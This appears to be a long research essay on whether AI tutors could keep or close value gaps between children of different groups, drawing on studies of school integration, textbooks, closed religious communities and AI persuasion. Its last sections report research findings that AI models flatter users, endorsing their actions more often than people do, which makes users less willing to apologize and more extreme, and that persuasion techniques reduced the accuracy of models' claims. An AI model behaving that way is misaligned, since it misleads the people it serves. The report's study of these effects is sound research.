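The way a school organizes its day also seems to affect how racially segregated friendships are. They were less segregated where clubs and teams were racially mixed, and where students made friends mostly within their own grade and so had fewer people to choose from. Schools whose clubs were one standard deviation more mixed had friendship segregation about a third of a standard deviation lower. Moody observed each school only once, so friendly relations between races could have produced the mixed clubs. Moody replies that staff have a good deal of control over who joins clubs.

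### How mixing closes a gap

The own-group share, h, is the share of a child's influences outside the family that comes from the family's own group. Take two groups of equal size and the blending model from the last section. Parents have weight τ, and everyone else has weight 1 − τ. For a devout family's child,

child's value = τ × devout average + (1 − τ) × [h × devout average + (1 − h) × secular average]

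The equation for a secular family's child is the same with the two groups exchanged. Subtracting it from the first and dividing by the parents' gap gives the gap ratio:

λ = τ + (1 − τ)(2h − 1)

The formula is equivalent to λ = 1 − 2(1 − τ)(1 − h), where (1 − τ)(1 − h) is the fraction of a child's values that comes from the other group. Each group's children move toward the other group by that fraction of the gap, so the gap shrinks by twice that fraction. With full mixing, h is 0.5 and λ equals τ, as in the last section.

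With τ at 0.3, the 40-point gap between the town's devout and secular families would develop as follows.

| Own-group share (h) | Gap ratio (λ) | Gap after one generation | Gap after three | Generations until the gap halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 12 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 23 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 34 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 37 | 32 | about 9.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 | never |

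If a generation lasts 30 years, the gap halves in about 40 years when h is 0.7 and in almost three centuries when h is 0.95. Raising h from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than one generation to the halving time, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds about five. Losing the last few contacts with the other group therefore slows the narrowing of the gap far more than losing the first few.

λ cannot exceed 1, no matter how separate the children are. Less mixing slows convergence, but in this model it cannot push the groups further apart, because every child ends up somewhere between the two groups' averages. A widening gap would need some other cause, such as parents who instill values more extreme than their own.

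Parents and peers can also substitute for each other in the formula. Starting from τ = 0.3 and h = 0.7, halving either the weight of people outside the family or the other group's share of those people raises λ to 0.79. A family that can't change whom its child meets can get the same result by reducing how much those people influence the child.

When two groups differ in size, the smaller one usually changes more. Suppose devout families are a tenth of the town, and 70 percent of their children's outside influences are devout. If contacts between the groups run both ways, only about 3 percent of the secular children's outside influences are devout. In one generation, the devout children then move 8.4 points toward the secular average, and the secular children move 0.9 points toward the devout average. The gap narrows by less than a quarter, but a devout parent would reasonably see the children's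 shift as assimilation.

Realistic values of h are hard to estimate. In a school with two equal groups, Moody's average ratio of 1.84 would mean that about 65 percent of a student's friends belong to her own group. At τ = 0.3 that gives a λ of 0.51, close to the halving per generation that the town example assumed for ordinary mixing. The most biased meeting rates that Currarini and colleagues estimated would put h above 0.9. Both figures are for same-race friendships, and children also learn from teachers, coaches and television, so the true share for religion or politics could be quite different.

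### When groups have nothing left in common

The blending model treats h as fixed, though people who have grown more alike probably also talk more. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built that feedback into a well-known simulation (1997). Each person in it has a fixed place, a few neighbors and a list of cultural features, such as language, religion and favorite sport. Two neighbors interact at a rate proportional to the number of features they share (Lanchier, *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited*, 2012), and each interaction gives them one more feature in common. Neighbors who share two of five features interact twice as often as those who share one, and neighbors who share none never interact.

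Everyone in this model becomes more like someone else, yet whole regions can end up with nothing in common. Suppose a devout boy and a secular girl share only a love of soccer. If the boy's other friends take up baseball and he follows them, he becomes more like those friends but loses his last connection with the girl. Neither can influence the other again unless a third person gives them something new to share. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* proves that the process always stops changing eventually. In the blending model, by contrast, even a little contact eventually eliminates the differences between people.

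There are reasons to doubt this model. Flache and Macy (2008) argue in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* that its main implications may change profoundly if people are influenced by several others at once instead of one at a time. Real children in the same town also share a language, a climate and usually a school, so they rarely have nothing in common. The model is more useful for explaining what keeps influence going, which is having something to talk about. Devout and secular children who watch the same cartoons can talk about them at lunch. If each child's AI made up stories and games for that child alone, they might lose that shared subject, even if none of the stories had any moral content.

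### What schools have done to children's politics

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when the groups have equal status, work toward a common goal and have the support of people in authority. School integration provides some of the best tests of this "contact hypothesis", because courts and school boards sometimes decided which children went to school together.

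Starting in the 1970s, Charlotte, North Carolina, bused children across the city to keep every school racially balanced. In 2002 the district stopped and drew new school boundaries, some of which cut through neighborhoods. Billings, Chyn and Haggag (2021), in *The Long-Run Effects of School Racial Diversity on Political Identity*, compared children who had lived in the same small area but on opposite sides of a new boundary. They looked up 35,757 former pupils in voter records from 2019, when the average pupil was 29. Among White pupils, assignment to a school with 10 percentage points more minority pupils lowered the chance of being a registered Republican by 1.9 points, from an average of 16.4 percent. That effect is roughly 15 percent as large as the correlation between parents and children in Republican registration. The estimated effect was larger for children who were in middle school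 at the time than for those already in high school, though the difference could be due to chance.

Having more White classmates had no detectable effect on whether minority pupils registered as Republicans or Democrats, although the blending model predicts that both groups move. The estimated effect on White pupils is also larger than the model predicts. About 16 percent of the White pupils and 2 percent of the minority pupils became registered Republicans. If White children became the average of their schoolmates, replacing a tenth of their White schoolmates with minority ones would lower their Republican registration by about 1.5 percentage points. The estimated drop is larger than that, even though the children's actual schools changed much less than their assigned ones. The estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 0.6 to 3.2 points, but White pupils probably did more than copy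 their classmates' politics. One explanation that Billings and colleagues consider is that White pupils became less prejudiced. Another is that White children with White classmates learn that the Republican Party is the party for people like them.

In 1975, a court ordered schools in the Louisville area of Kentucky to integrate. It used race and the first letter of each child's surname to decide which years the child would be bused. For example, White students named Adams who were due to graduate in 1977 were bused to formerly Black schools in the inner city, while those named Davis stayed in the suburbs. In *A Different World*, Kaplan, Spenkuch and Tuttle (2025) used yearbooks to trace White men from the classes of 1970 to 1980 and matched 18,541 of them to a single voter record. More than forty years later, being assigned to busing had raised the share registered as Democrats by 3.0 to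 3.5 percentage points. The effect was about the same for one year of busing as for two.

The comparison isolates the effect of going to school in a poor part of the city, not of racial mixing, because every school in the district had integrated and the students who stayed in the suburbs had Black classmates too. In the raw figures, the politics of the White students who stayed followed the trend of earlier classes, with no visible break when Black pupils arrived. Kaplan and colleagues also surveyed 559 former students. Bused students were more likely to remember poverty at their school and to have had poor friends. They were also much less inclined to believe that people earn their success, by more than three times the difference between Democrats and Republicans in the survey. The survey detected no effect on racial prejudice and no clear rise in interracial friendships.

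Many White parents took their children out of integrated public schools. Students due to be bused were especially likely to leave, often for Catholic schools. Further south, whole communities withdrew. In *How Backlash in Schools Shaped the Political Evolution of People and Places*, Graves Williamson and Holcomb (2025) studied "segregation academies", the all-White private schools that opened across the South as public schools integrated. They digitized more than 500 South Carolina yearbooks and compared White students who were of school age when an academy opened in their county with older students and with students in counties that had none. Among White men (and a few who were neither White nor Black) registered to vote in 2024, exposure to an academy raised the chance of being a Republican by 7.6 percentage points. The effect was 15.7 points where the academies had drawn enough children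 to shrink public enrollment. Black men's registration did not change.

The South Carolina result fits the idea that separation keeps groups apart, but the academies also taught and celebrated segregation, so reduced contact may not explain all of it. In national survey data, White people who had grown up near an academy expressed more personal aversion to Black people, such as reluctance to live near them, but no more conservative views on racial policy. That comparison covers only people who still lived in their childhood county, and those who had left may have differed.

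Neighbors may matter as well as classmates. Jacob Brown and colleagues linked the 1940 census to voter records for more than 650,000 men. PsyPost reports that White men who had a Black neighbor as children were more likely to be registered Democrats as late as 2017, even compared with men from the same neighborhood who had none. Because families can choose their neighbors, Brown and colleagues tested whether White families with liberal racial views had chosen to live beside Black families, and found that this did not explain the result.

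All of these studies rely mainly on party registration, which researchers use because it is public, lasting and easy to match to school records. But it is an imperfect measure of values, since someone may register as a Democrat because of their union, their neighbors or the local primary. In Charlotte, minority pupils assigned to schools with more minority classmates were more likely to register without a party, but they may not have been politically independent. Among unaffiliated minority voters who took part in a 2016 presidential primary, 93 percent chose the Democratic one. The Kentucky question about earned success comes closer to measuring an outlook on life, though it is partly about a factual belief. None of these results shows that children's views became more alike on how much to obey their parents or what they owe a neighbor.

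### When contact does little or does harm

Gautam Rao (2019) studied private schools in Delhi that had to admit poor children. According to Kaplan and colleagues, he found that the wealthy pupils became more generous and discriminated less against the poor. Billings and colleagues report that these pupils also made more friends across class lines, and note that these are short-run effects.

Contact can also backfire. Matt Lowe (2021) studied Indian cricket players from different castes. According to Kaplan and colleagues, playing on the same team increased friendships across caste, and playing against each other reduced them. This supports Allport's condition about common goals and suggests that h is too simple a measure. Two children who compete for a place at a selective school count as contact in the formula, but they may end up liking each other's group less.

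Results vary even in friendlier settings. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green (2019) reviewed experiments on contact and found that it usually helps. Billings and colleagues cite the review among those that largely confirm the hypothesis. But *School Desegregation and Political Preferences* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Tuttle, 2021), an early draft of the Kentucky study, quotes the review's finding that programs against ethnic or racial prejudice produced "substantially weaker effects". Most researchers have studied how contact changes the majority. The few studies of minority groups find a weaker link between contact and prejudice, which is consistent with the lack of change among minority pupils in Charlotte.

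There is strong evidence that childhood peers can shape political loyalties for decades, but much weaker evidence that mixing reliably brings groups' deeper values together. An AI that reduced contact between groups would probably slow their convergence on some questions, but by less than the formula implies where that contact had been hostile or superficial.

### Whose company AI replaces

Time with an AI tutor or companion replaces time spent on something else. Suppose a child gets 20 hours a week of influence from people outside the family, 14 from the family's own group and 6 from the other group, so h is 0.7. An AI then replaces 5 of those hours. It may be neutral and add nothing to the child's values, or it may reflect the family's outlook and count as one more member of the family's group. The hours are invented, and τ stays at 0.3.

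| Hours the AI replaces | The AI's outlook | Own-group share (h) | Gap ratio (λ) | 40-point gap after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.70 | 0.58 | 8 |
| 5 with the family's own group | neutral | 0.60 | 0.44 | 3 |
| 5 in proportion from both groups | neutral | 0.70 | 0.58 | 8 |
| 5 in proportion from both groups | the family's | 0.78 | 0.69 | 13 |
| 5 with the other group | neutral | 0.93 | 0.91 | 30 |
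| 5 with the other group | the family's | 0.95 | 0.93 | 32 |

In this example, whose company the child loses matters much more than what the AI believes. A neutral arithmetic tutor that takes the place of a mixed after-school club leaves a gap of 30 points after three generations. An AI that shares the family's outlook but replaces a cross-section of the child's company leaves 13. Parents and regulators who look only at what an AI tells children could miss the larger effect. (Less time with other people might also give parents more weight. If influence strictly follows time, λ for the neutral AI that draws on both groups rises from 0.58 to 0.62.)

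If AI takes up time that children would spend with peers, there are reasons to expect them to lose contact with children from other groups first. McPherson and colleagues report that ties between dissimilar people end more often than ties between similar people. A child with less time for friends may stop seeing an acquaintance from chess club before she stops seeing her best friend from church. Classrooms are also often more mixed than the friendship groups children form in them, so teaching children at home with AI would remove some of the most mixed hours of their week.

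The friendship model of Currarini and colleagues suggests otherwise. They did not apply it to AI, but if a companion is fun to talk to, students give up more for each hour they spend looking for friends. Under the model's estimates, a 10 percent increase in what they give up reduces the number of friends by about 19 percent. The reduction is the same for every group, so the mix of friends doesn't change. It would change only if the companion appealed more to some groups than others, or was a better substitute for some friends than for others. The second seems plausible. A companion that always understands a girl's jokes competes most directly with friends who sometimes don't, and those friends are more likely to come from a different background.

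Children's accounts of how they use AI suggest that it has replaced friends only to a limited extent so far. In the surveys described earlier, schoolwork was a much more common use than company or chat, and many children would otherwise do homework alone or ask an adult. It is less reassuring that many Chinese pupils prefer AI to people when they are upset. However, the surveys measure how many children turn to AI, not what they would have done otherwise. A lonely child who talks to a companion at midnight may lose sleep but no time with other people. To measure how much AI replaces time with others, researchers would need to record whom children spend time with before and after they start using it, and which group those people belong to.

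Schools that teach mainly through AI could move h in either direction. If tutors covered the academic work in the morning and left the afternoon for plays, sports and group projects, children would spend more time in the kind of cooperative contact that Allport recommended. Individual tutoring could also let schools drop academic tracks, which Moody expected to keep races apart where schools place minority students disproportionately in the lower tracks. But a school where everyone learns at their own pace has less need for grade levels. Moody found less racial segregation where friendships stayed within a grade, so mixing ages freely might give children more room to seek out others like themselves.

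AI could also make it easier to leave mixed schools. Segregation academies were often hastily founded and poorly taught. Graves Williamson and Holcomb cite earlier work which found that the academies harmed White children's later education and employment, and they attribute this to the quality of the schooling. A good AI tutor would let any group run its own school with less harm to its children's prospects, even a dozen families who could not afford a chemistry teacher.

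## Teaching: what separate curricula and closed communities achieve

The devout parents who wrote instructions for their tutor were writing a curriculum. A ministry that sets the defaults for every tutor in its schools does the same on a larger scale. Churches and governments have long tried to teach children values, and in a few cases researchers can estimate the effect of this teaching while children's classmates stayed much the same. The results bear on whether groups could move further apart. In the last section's formula, every child was between the two groups' averages, but teaching could push a child outside that range.

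### A new textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, almost every Chinese province replaced its high school politics textbooks, though not all in the same year. The government said openly that it wanted to shape students' views. Pupils who entered high school in the year of the change used the new books for three years, while those one year ahead kept the old ones. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones, allowing for differences between provinces and year groups.

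Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, rated China as more democratic and were more skeptical of free markets. These shifts were around 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate: of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred view, the share who held it because of the textbook. The median across their questions was 8 percent. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 3 to 8 percent for the American television channel Fox News.

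Teaching methods did not measurably change, and pupils had the same kinds of classmates as before. But all of those classmates read the new book too, so the estimates include any effect of pupils talking to one another. A tutor set up by one family would teach one child whose friends were learning something else, so it might have less effect.

The textbooks most clearly affected students' views on partly factual questions, such as whether officials take bribes. The reform mostly failed to achieve its aims on matters closer to values. Students did not report a significantly stronger Chinese identity, and their support for environmental protection, which the government wanted to increase, fell if anything. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also valued.

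The effects did not differ significantly between students with and without parents in the Communist Party. Only 18.6 percent of the students invited to the online survey answered it. A follow-up survey on paper, which 78 percent of those invited completed, found effects in the same direction for eight of twelve groups of questions. Peking University's students had learned their textbooks unusually well, but they also have a reputation for liberal views, so other Chinese pupils could have changed either more or less.

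One national textbook moves all groups in the same direction. Suppose instead that the town's devout and secular children used separate curricula written to pull them apart, each about as effective as the Chinese one. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 15 percent of that is 3 points, so the two curricula together add 6 points to the gap in every generation. With ordinary mixing, which halves the gap each time, the 40-point gap would fall to 26, then to 19, and level off at 12 instead of disappearing. With an own-group share of 0.9, where λ was 0.86, it would rise slowly from 40 points toward 43. In general, if the curricula add the same amount every generation, the gap settles at that amount divided by 1 − λ. Separate teaching therefore has a much larger effect on the gap when children rarely meet the other group. The 20-point spread is invented,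 and the calculation assumes that a curriculum can shift values as much as the Chinese one shifted opinions of officials.

### Schooling under the Nazis

The Chinese students had all left high school within the previous four years. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for effects more than half a century later, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents. They classed respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews. About 10 percent of those born in the 1930s, who were only 6 to 15 years old when the war ended, met this definition, compared with 3.6 percent of everyone else. The difference was 5.8 percentage points after adjusting for education and other characteristics.

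The Nazi regime taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum, made the Hitler Youth compulsory and spread the same message by radio and film. Voigtländer and Voth found no larger effect in towns with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members, and they conclude that schools and youth organizations probably mattered most. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because schooling changed everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected schools for comparison, and children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat.

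The effect depended heavily on what people in a town already believed. Before the First World War, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish program had run in national elections. Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of committed anti-Semitism by about 4 percentage points in towns where these parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had averaged 10 percent of the vote. The differences between towns grew even though the regime gave all children much the same teaching.

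There is less evidence about individual families. Voigtländer and Voth quote Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader, who wrote that his generation had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few parents were. Their earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), reports evidence that parents passed anti-Semitism on to their children. The later paper adds that in towns where indoctrination had been most effective, even people born after 1975 were more anti-Semitic than the town's early voting would predict. If the indoctrination caused this, then teaching entrenched a difference between places.

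### When teaching backfires

In about 1919, Ohio and Indiana banned German from their elementary schools, including private and religious ones, partly to make immigrants' children more patriotic, while neighboring Michigan and Kentucky did not. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) traced children of German parents who lived near the borders of these states and compared those young enough to have been in school during the ban with those who were too old. The affected children grew up more German. They were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group, and they gave their sons more distinctively German names, equivalent to choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. The affected men were about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer for the American army in the Second World War, a large drop given that only 13 percent of younger men volunteered. The marriage result is the least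 certain because it weakened under a statistical test suited to comparing only four states.

Fouka's explanation, which follows Bisin and Verdier's model, is that parents who cared about German did more at home and in church when schools stopped teaching it. As the model predicts, the effect on names was stronger in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population. It was also stronger where there were more Lutherans, who were especially committed to German-language schooling. For children with only one German parent, the effect on names disappeared or reversed and the effect on marriage was smaller, though volunteering fell just as much. The ban therefore widened differences among German Americans in names and marriage.

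Most immigrants did not react this way. According to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, a companion study found that English-only school laws had very little average effect on immigrant children's literacy, schooling or military service. German Americans were unusual in having a large network of their own schools and churches.

Half a century later, the Indonesian government tried to outbuild religious schools instead of restricting what they taught. Between 1973 and 1980 it built more than 61,000 primary schools with a single secular curriculum. *Religion, Education, and the State* (Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx, 2025) found that Islamic organizations opened more schools in the same places, paying for them with local donations and religious endowments. For each additional state school per 1,000 children, children became 7 percent less likely to finish their education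 at an Islamic primary school. But they became about 5 percent more likely to finish at an Islamic school of some level, because many now wanted a secondary education and state secondary schools had too few places.

The children who grew up with more state schools did not become more attached to the state's secular ideology. More of them could read Arabic, and each additional school raised an index of religious practices, such as daily prayer and fasting, by 19 percent. Their own children were also more likely to read Arabic, including some who never attended a formal Islamic school. Bazzi and colleagues found no increase in support for Islamist politics, although those estimates are imprecise.

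Indonesia is a weaker test of the effect of teaching than China, because children's classmates changed along with their lessons. The shortage of secondary school places may also explain more of the result than resentment does. AI tutors could help either a ministry or a mosque relieve such a shortage.

Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, lists language policies that succeeded in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia, and others that provoked backlash in Turkey and Prussia. She concludes that governments are more likely to succeed when their goals are attainable, when joining the majority brings benefits and when enforcement is strict. The cases also differ in whether families had other teachers. German Americans and Indonesian Muslims had their own religious institutions, while the Nazi regime controlled both schools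 and youth groups, and Chinese pupils needed the official textbook for their college entrance exam. A government that imposed its own AI tutor on unwilling families might meet more resistance than Ohio did, because parents could set up a rival tutor for very little money. Where parents choose the tutor, the lessons already match what children are taught at home, and the closest precedents are communities that run their own schools.

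### Communities that teach their own

The Amish are Christian communities in North America that limit modern technology and usually end schooling at about age 14. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number at 421,200, up 32 percent since 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church as young adults. Almost all of the growth comes from members' children rather than converts. According to Penn State, researchers could find only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years, though Amish America notes that the researchers' data mainly cover 2002 to 2011.

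The Amish make up about 0.1 percent of the population, so in the two-trait model their children would almost never pick up the faith from a random adult. Retention of 85 percent therefore implies a parental transmission rate of about 0.85, close to the 0.83 in the row of the earlier table where effort was easiest. In practice, this rate reflects the work of the whole community as well as parents. The Amish use every form of parental effort listed in *Cultural Transmission and Religion* (Bisin, Carvalho and Verdier, 2022), from teaching to marriage within the faith, and nobody can say how much of their retention is due to the schools.

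Amish groups differ greatly in how many of their children stay. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6 percent of children leave the more traditional groups, compared with about half in the most progressive. If those rates held for three generations and nobody returned, about 83 percent of a traditional family's great-grandchildren would still be Amish, compared with 13 percent of a progressive family's. Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish, attributes the difference to seclusion. The more traditional groups live in more remote places, and the outside world can seem distant and intimidating to their children. Progressive families live much like neighboring groups that permit cars, so their children would have to change less about their lives to leave.

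In many Amish communities, a young person who leaves before baptism can keep ordinary contact with relatives, while a baptized member who leaves risks being shunned. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* reports that only a few leave after baptism. People who leave the Amish tend to stay close to Amish settlements, according to Penn State, so they may keep some of their values after changing churches.

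Haredi Jews live in strictly Orthodox communities that also run their own schools. Most of their children stay in the community, although estimates depend on how a survey defines leaving. Many Haredi boys' schools in Israel teach little mathematics or English beyond the elementary years. A young man who leaves may have to catch up on years of schooling while losing the support of family and friends.

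High retention can reflect these costs and selection as well as conviction. Each generation of Amish parents is made up of people who stayed, so if a willingness to stay runs in families, through upbringing or genes, retention would rise over time even if the teaching never improved. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* cites a case study in which retention rose between the 1930s and 2000 from the upper 70s to 90 percent. Over roughly the same period, many Amish communities moved their children from rural public schools into their own, but their work and the world around them also changed.

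Latter-day Saints offer a rough comparison, since most of their children in the United States go to ordinary schools. Brigham Young University (2026) puts their current retention at about 50 percent, down from 82 percent in the 1980s. The strongest predictors of leaving among young people were their political ideology and not feeling God's presence in daily life. But 54 percent of those who left still considered religion or spirituality important, so the number of people who leave a church overstates how many abandon its values.

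### Religious schools, homeschooling and tolerance

Most research on religious schools suggests that they don't make children intolerant, as many people worry that teaching children apart from others will. *The Public Purposes of Private Education* (Shakeel, Wolf and colleagues, 2024) combined 531 estimates from 57 studies. On average, private schooling was associated with civic outcomes 0.055 standard deviations better than public schooling, roughly the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. The evidence was especially strong for political tolerance and for political knowledge and skills. Religious schools did better than secular private ones. Shakeel told *Governing* that this was surprising because many people doubt that religious schools can produce good citizens.

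These are associations, and parents who choose and pay for a private school differ from other parents in ways that researchers cannot fully measure. Families who discuss public affairs at home might raise tolerant children whatever school they use. Some schools can also have the opposite effect from the average, as the all-White private schools of the American South probably did. Still, if separate schooling reliably bred intolerance, the 57 studies should show some sign of it, but their average effect is positive.

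Research on homeschooling is thinner. Albert Cheng (2014) surveyed students at an evangelical Christian university and found that those with more years of homeschooling were more politically tolerant, meaning more willing to grant basic civil liberties to groups they disagreed with. Selection is a serious problem here too, because the most isolated homeschooled children may never go to college, and a survey of college students would miss them.

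Tolerance is also different from agreement. The town's devout and secular children could defend each other's right to speak and still be 40 points apart on obedience. Shakeel and colleagues' results are good evidence against assuming that separate schooling makes people hostile to one another, but they do not show whether it keeps their values apart.

### What an AI tutor would change

Lack of money has limited separate schooling in the past. In Indonesia, Islamic schools multiplied fastest in villages that had more endowed property and gained more from a jump in the price of rice. Cheap tutoring would presumably help separate schooling spread too. But the effect may be limited, judging by the Amish. Their schools are already cheap, and most of what they give up to live apart is unrelated to tuition.

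Better teaching could make children in closed communities more likely to leave or more likely to stay. Fouka describes a model by Jean-Paul Carvalho and Mark Koyama in which minorities hold back from education because it carries the majority's culture. With an AI tutor, a Haredi boy could learn calculus without that culture. He would find it easier to earn a living if he left, but he would also give up less by staying. The historical cases cannot show which effect would be larger, because the communities that kept most of their children usually restricted both schooling and contact with outsiders. If Kraybill is right about seclusion, familiarity with outside life may matter more than qualifications, and a tutor need not provide it.

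The Chinese reform is the best evidence of what consistent teaching achieves. About 94 percent of the students recognized the textbook the researchers expected them to have used, yet three years of uniform lessons changed opinions only modestly. Unlike a textbook, however, an AI tutor can answer a child's own objections every time she raises them, and none of these cases includes a teacher that patient.

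Monitoring by a tutor would be even newer. Amish neighbors can see who owns a phone, and Hitler Youth leaders could see who missed a meeting, but neither could see what a child privately wondered about. If a tutor passes a child's questions on to her parents, they can respond to a doubt the day she raises it. A child who knows this may take her doubts elsewhere or stop voicing them. There is no historical evidence on which is more likely.

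Separate schools have also always needed adults who could teach. German parochial schools hired teachers born in Germany, but a small group with few educated members might have to hire outsiders. An outside teacher may be the only adult from another group whom a child knows well, and an AI tutor would remove the need to hire one. The reassuring findings on religious schools come from schools with human teachers and classmates, so they provide little evidence about a child who learns alone from a tutor that follows her parents' instructions.

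## How far conversation with an AI changes a person's values

An AI tutor can keep two groups apart or bring them closer only if talking with it changes what children think. Suppose the secular girl complains to her tutor that she has to look after her little brother every Saturday. The tutor might persuade her that brothers and sisters owe each other care. This is persuasion, a shift towards the position the AI argues for. Or the tutor might agree with her and list reasons why the arrangement is unfair. This is reinforcement, which would make her surer of what she already thought. If she confides in the tutor every evening and feels that it understands her, she may give more weight to what it says. This attachment could strengthen either effect.

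Persuasion can keep groups' values apart if each family chooses the AI's position, or bring them closer if the AI argues for the same view in every home. Reinforcement is more likely to keep them apart, because it strengthens views that a child has mostly picked up from family and friends.

### Persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion, with 19 AI models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI instructed to argue for a particular stance, and then rated their agreement again. They ended up about 8.5 points closer to the AI's stance than people who had no such conversation.

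In the first experiment, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message by the same model shifted them by about 6. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained, or between 3 and 4 points.

The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions 2.3 points more than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They also shifted opinions more than models told to use stories or moral reframing. (The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.) Facts about what a policy costs can change someone's opinion of it without changing what they want policy to achieve. The Chinese textbooks also had their clearest effects on partly factual questions. The girl's sense of what she owes her brother depends less on facts, so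 it may be harder for an AI to change.

Giving models information about the participant helped surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's first rating and the reasons behind it, and trained others with details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points to the 8.5, and no method added more than one point. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues that seems to conflict with this. GPT-4 with personal details was 81.7 percent more likely than a human opponent to increase a person's agreement, but that figure combines the effect of personalization with the effect of debating an AI instead of a human.

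In both cases the researchers had fixed the position in advance, and the AI used the personal details only to argue for it. A tutor that used months of a girl's remarks to decide which position to take would be much closer to reinforcing her existing views. We can't estimate the strength of that effect from the 0.43 points.

People can also act differently without changing their opinions much. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. The study, published in the journal PNAS in October, had 14,779 participants across two experiments. Signing meant entering one's name and email address on a separate website. Participants whose conversations encouraged them to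 sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than those who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. In the first experiment, they also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus payment to the organization behind the petition.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI might therefore widen differences in how two groups behave without changing their values. For example, a tutor could lead a devout boy to act on his sense of duty by volunteering weekly at his church, where he would meet more people who share it.

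These actions took little effort, the researchers paid people to take part, and participants signed straight after a seven-minute chat. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Three years of the new Chinese textbooks shifted students' opinions by about as much, but the students were asked for their opinions up to four years after leaving school.

AI is probably already more persuasive than most of the people a child meets. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at influencing both attitudes and charitable giving.

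A tutor also talks with a child hundreds of times, and the experiments provide little evidence on how such effects add up. Suppose one conversation a month shifts a view by 9 points, and 40 percent of that shift remains a month later. If the effect keeps fading at that rate, the total shift levels off at 15 points just after each conversation and almost disappears within six months of the last one. If the remaining 40 percent is permanent, a year of conversations produces a lasting shift of 43 points. A single follow-up after a month can't distinguish between these cases. Both calculations also assume that the twelfth conversation shifts the view as much as the first, which is doubtful.

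### Agreement

Outside experiments, few people ask an AI to change their minds, and AI models often side with the user on personal matters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. About half of the models' responses said the writer was not in the wrong.

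Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, people who had talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The version published in *Science* in 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, reports the same pattern in three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

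Whether to apologize is closer to a question of values than most of what these researchers measure. Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, and a child who heard many such replies might get less practice at considering other people and their views. But the experiment compared two AIs, so it can't show whether the sycophantic one made people less willing to apologize than they would have been with no AI.

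Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had participants discuss a divisive political issue, such as gun control or abortion, with a chatbot instructed either to affirm their views or to challenge them. A comparison group talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. An ordinary chatbot with no special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

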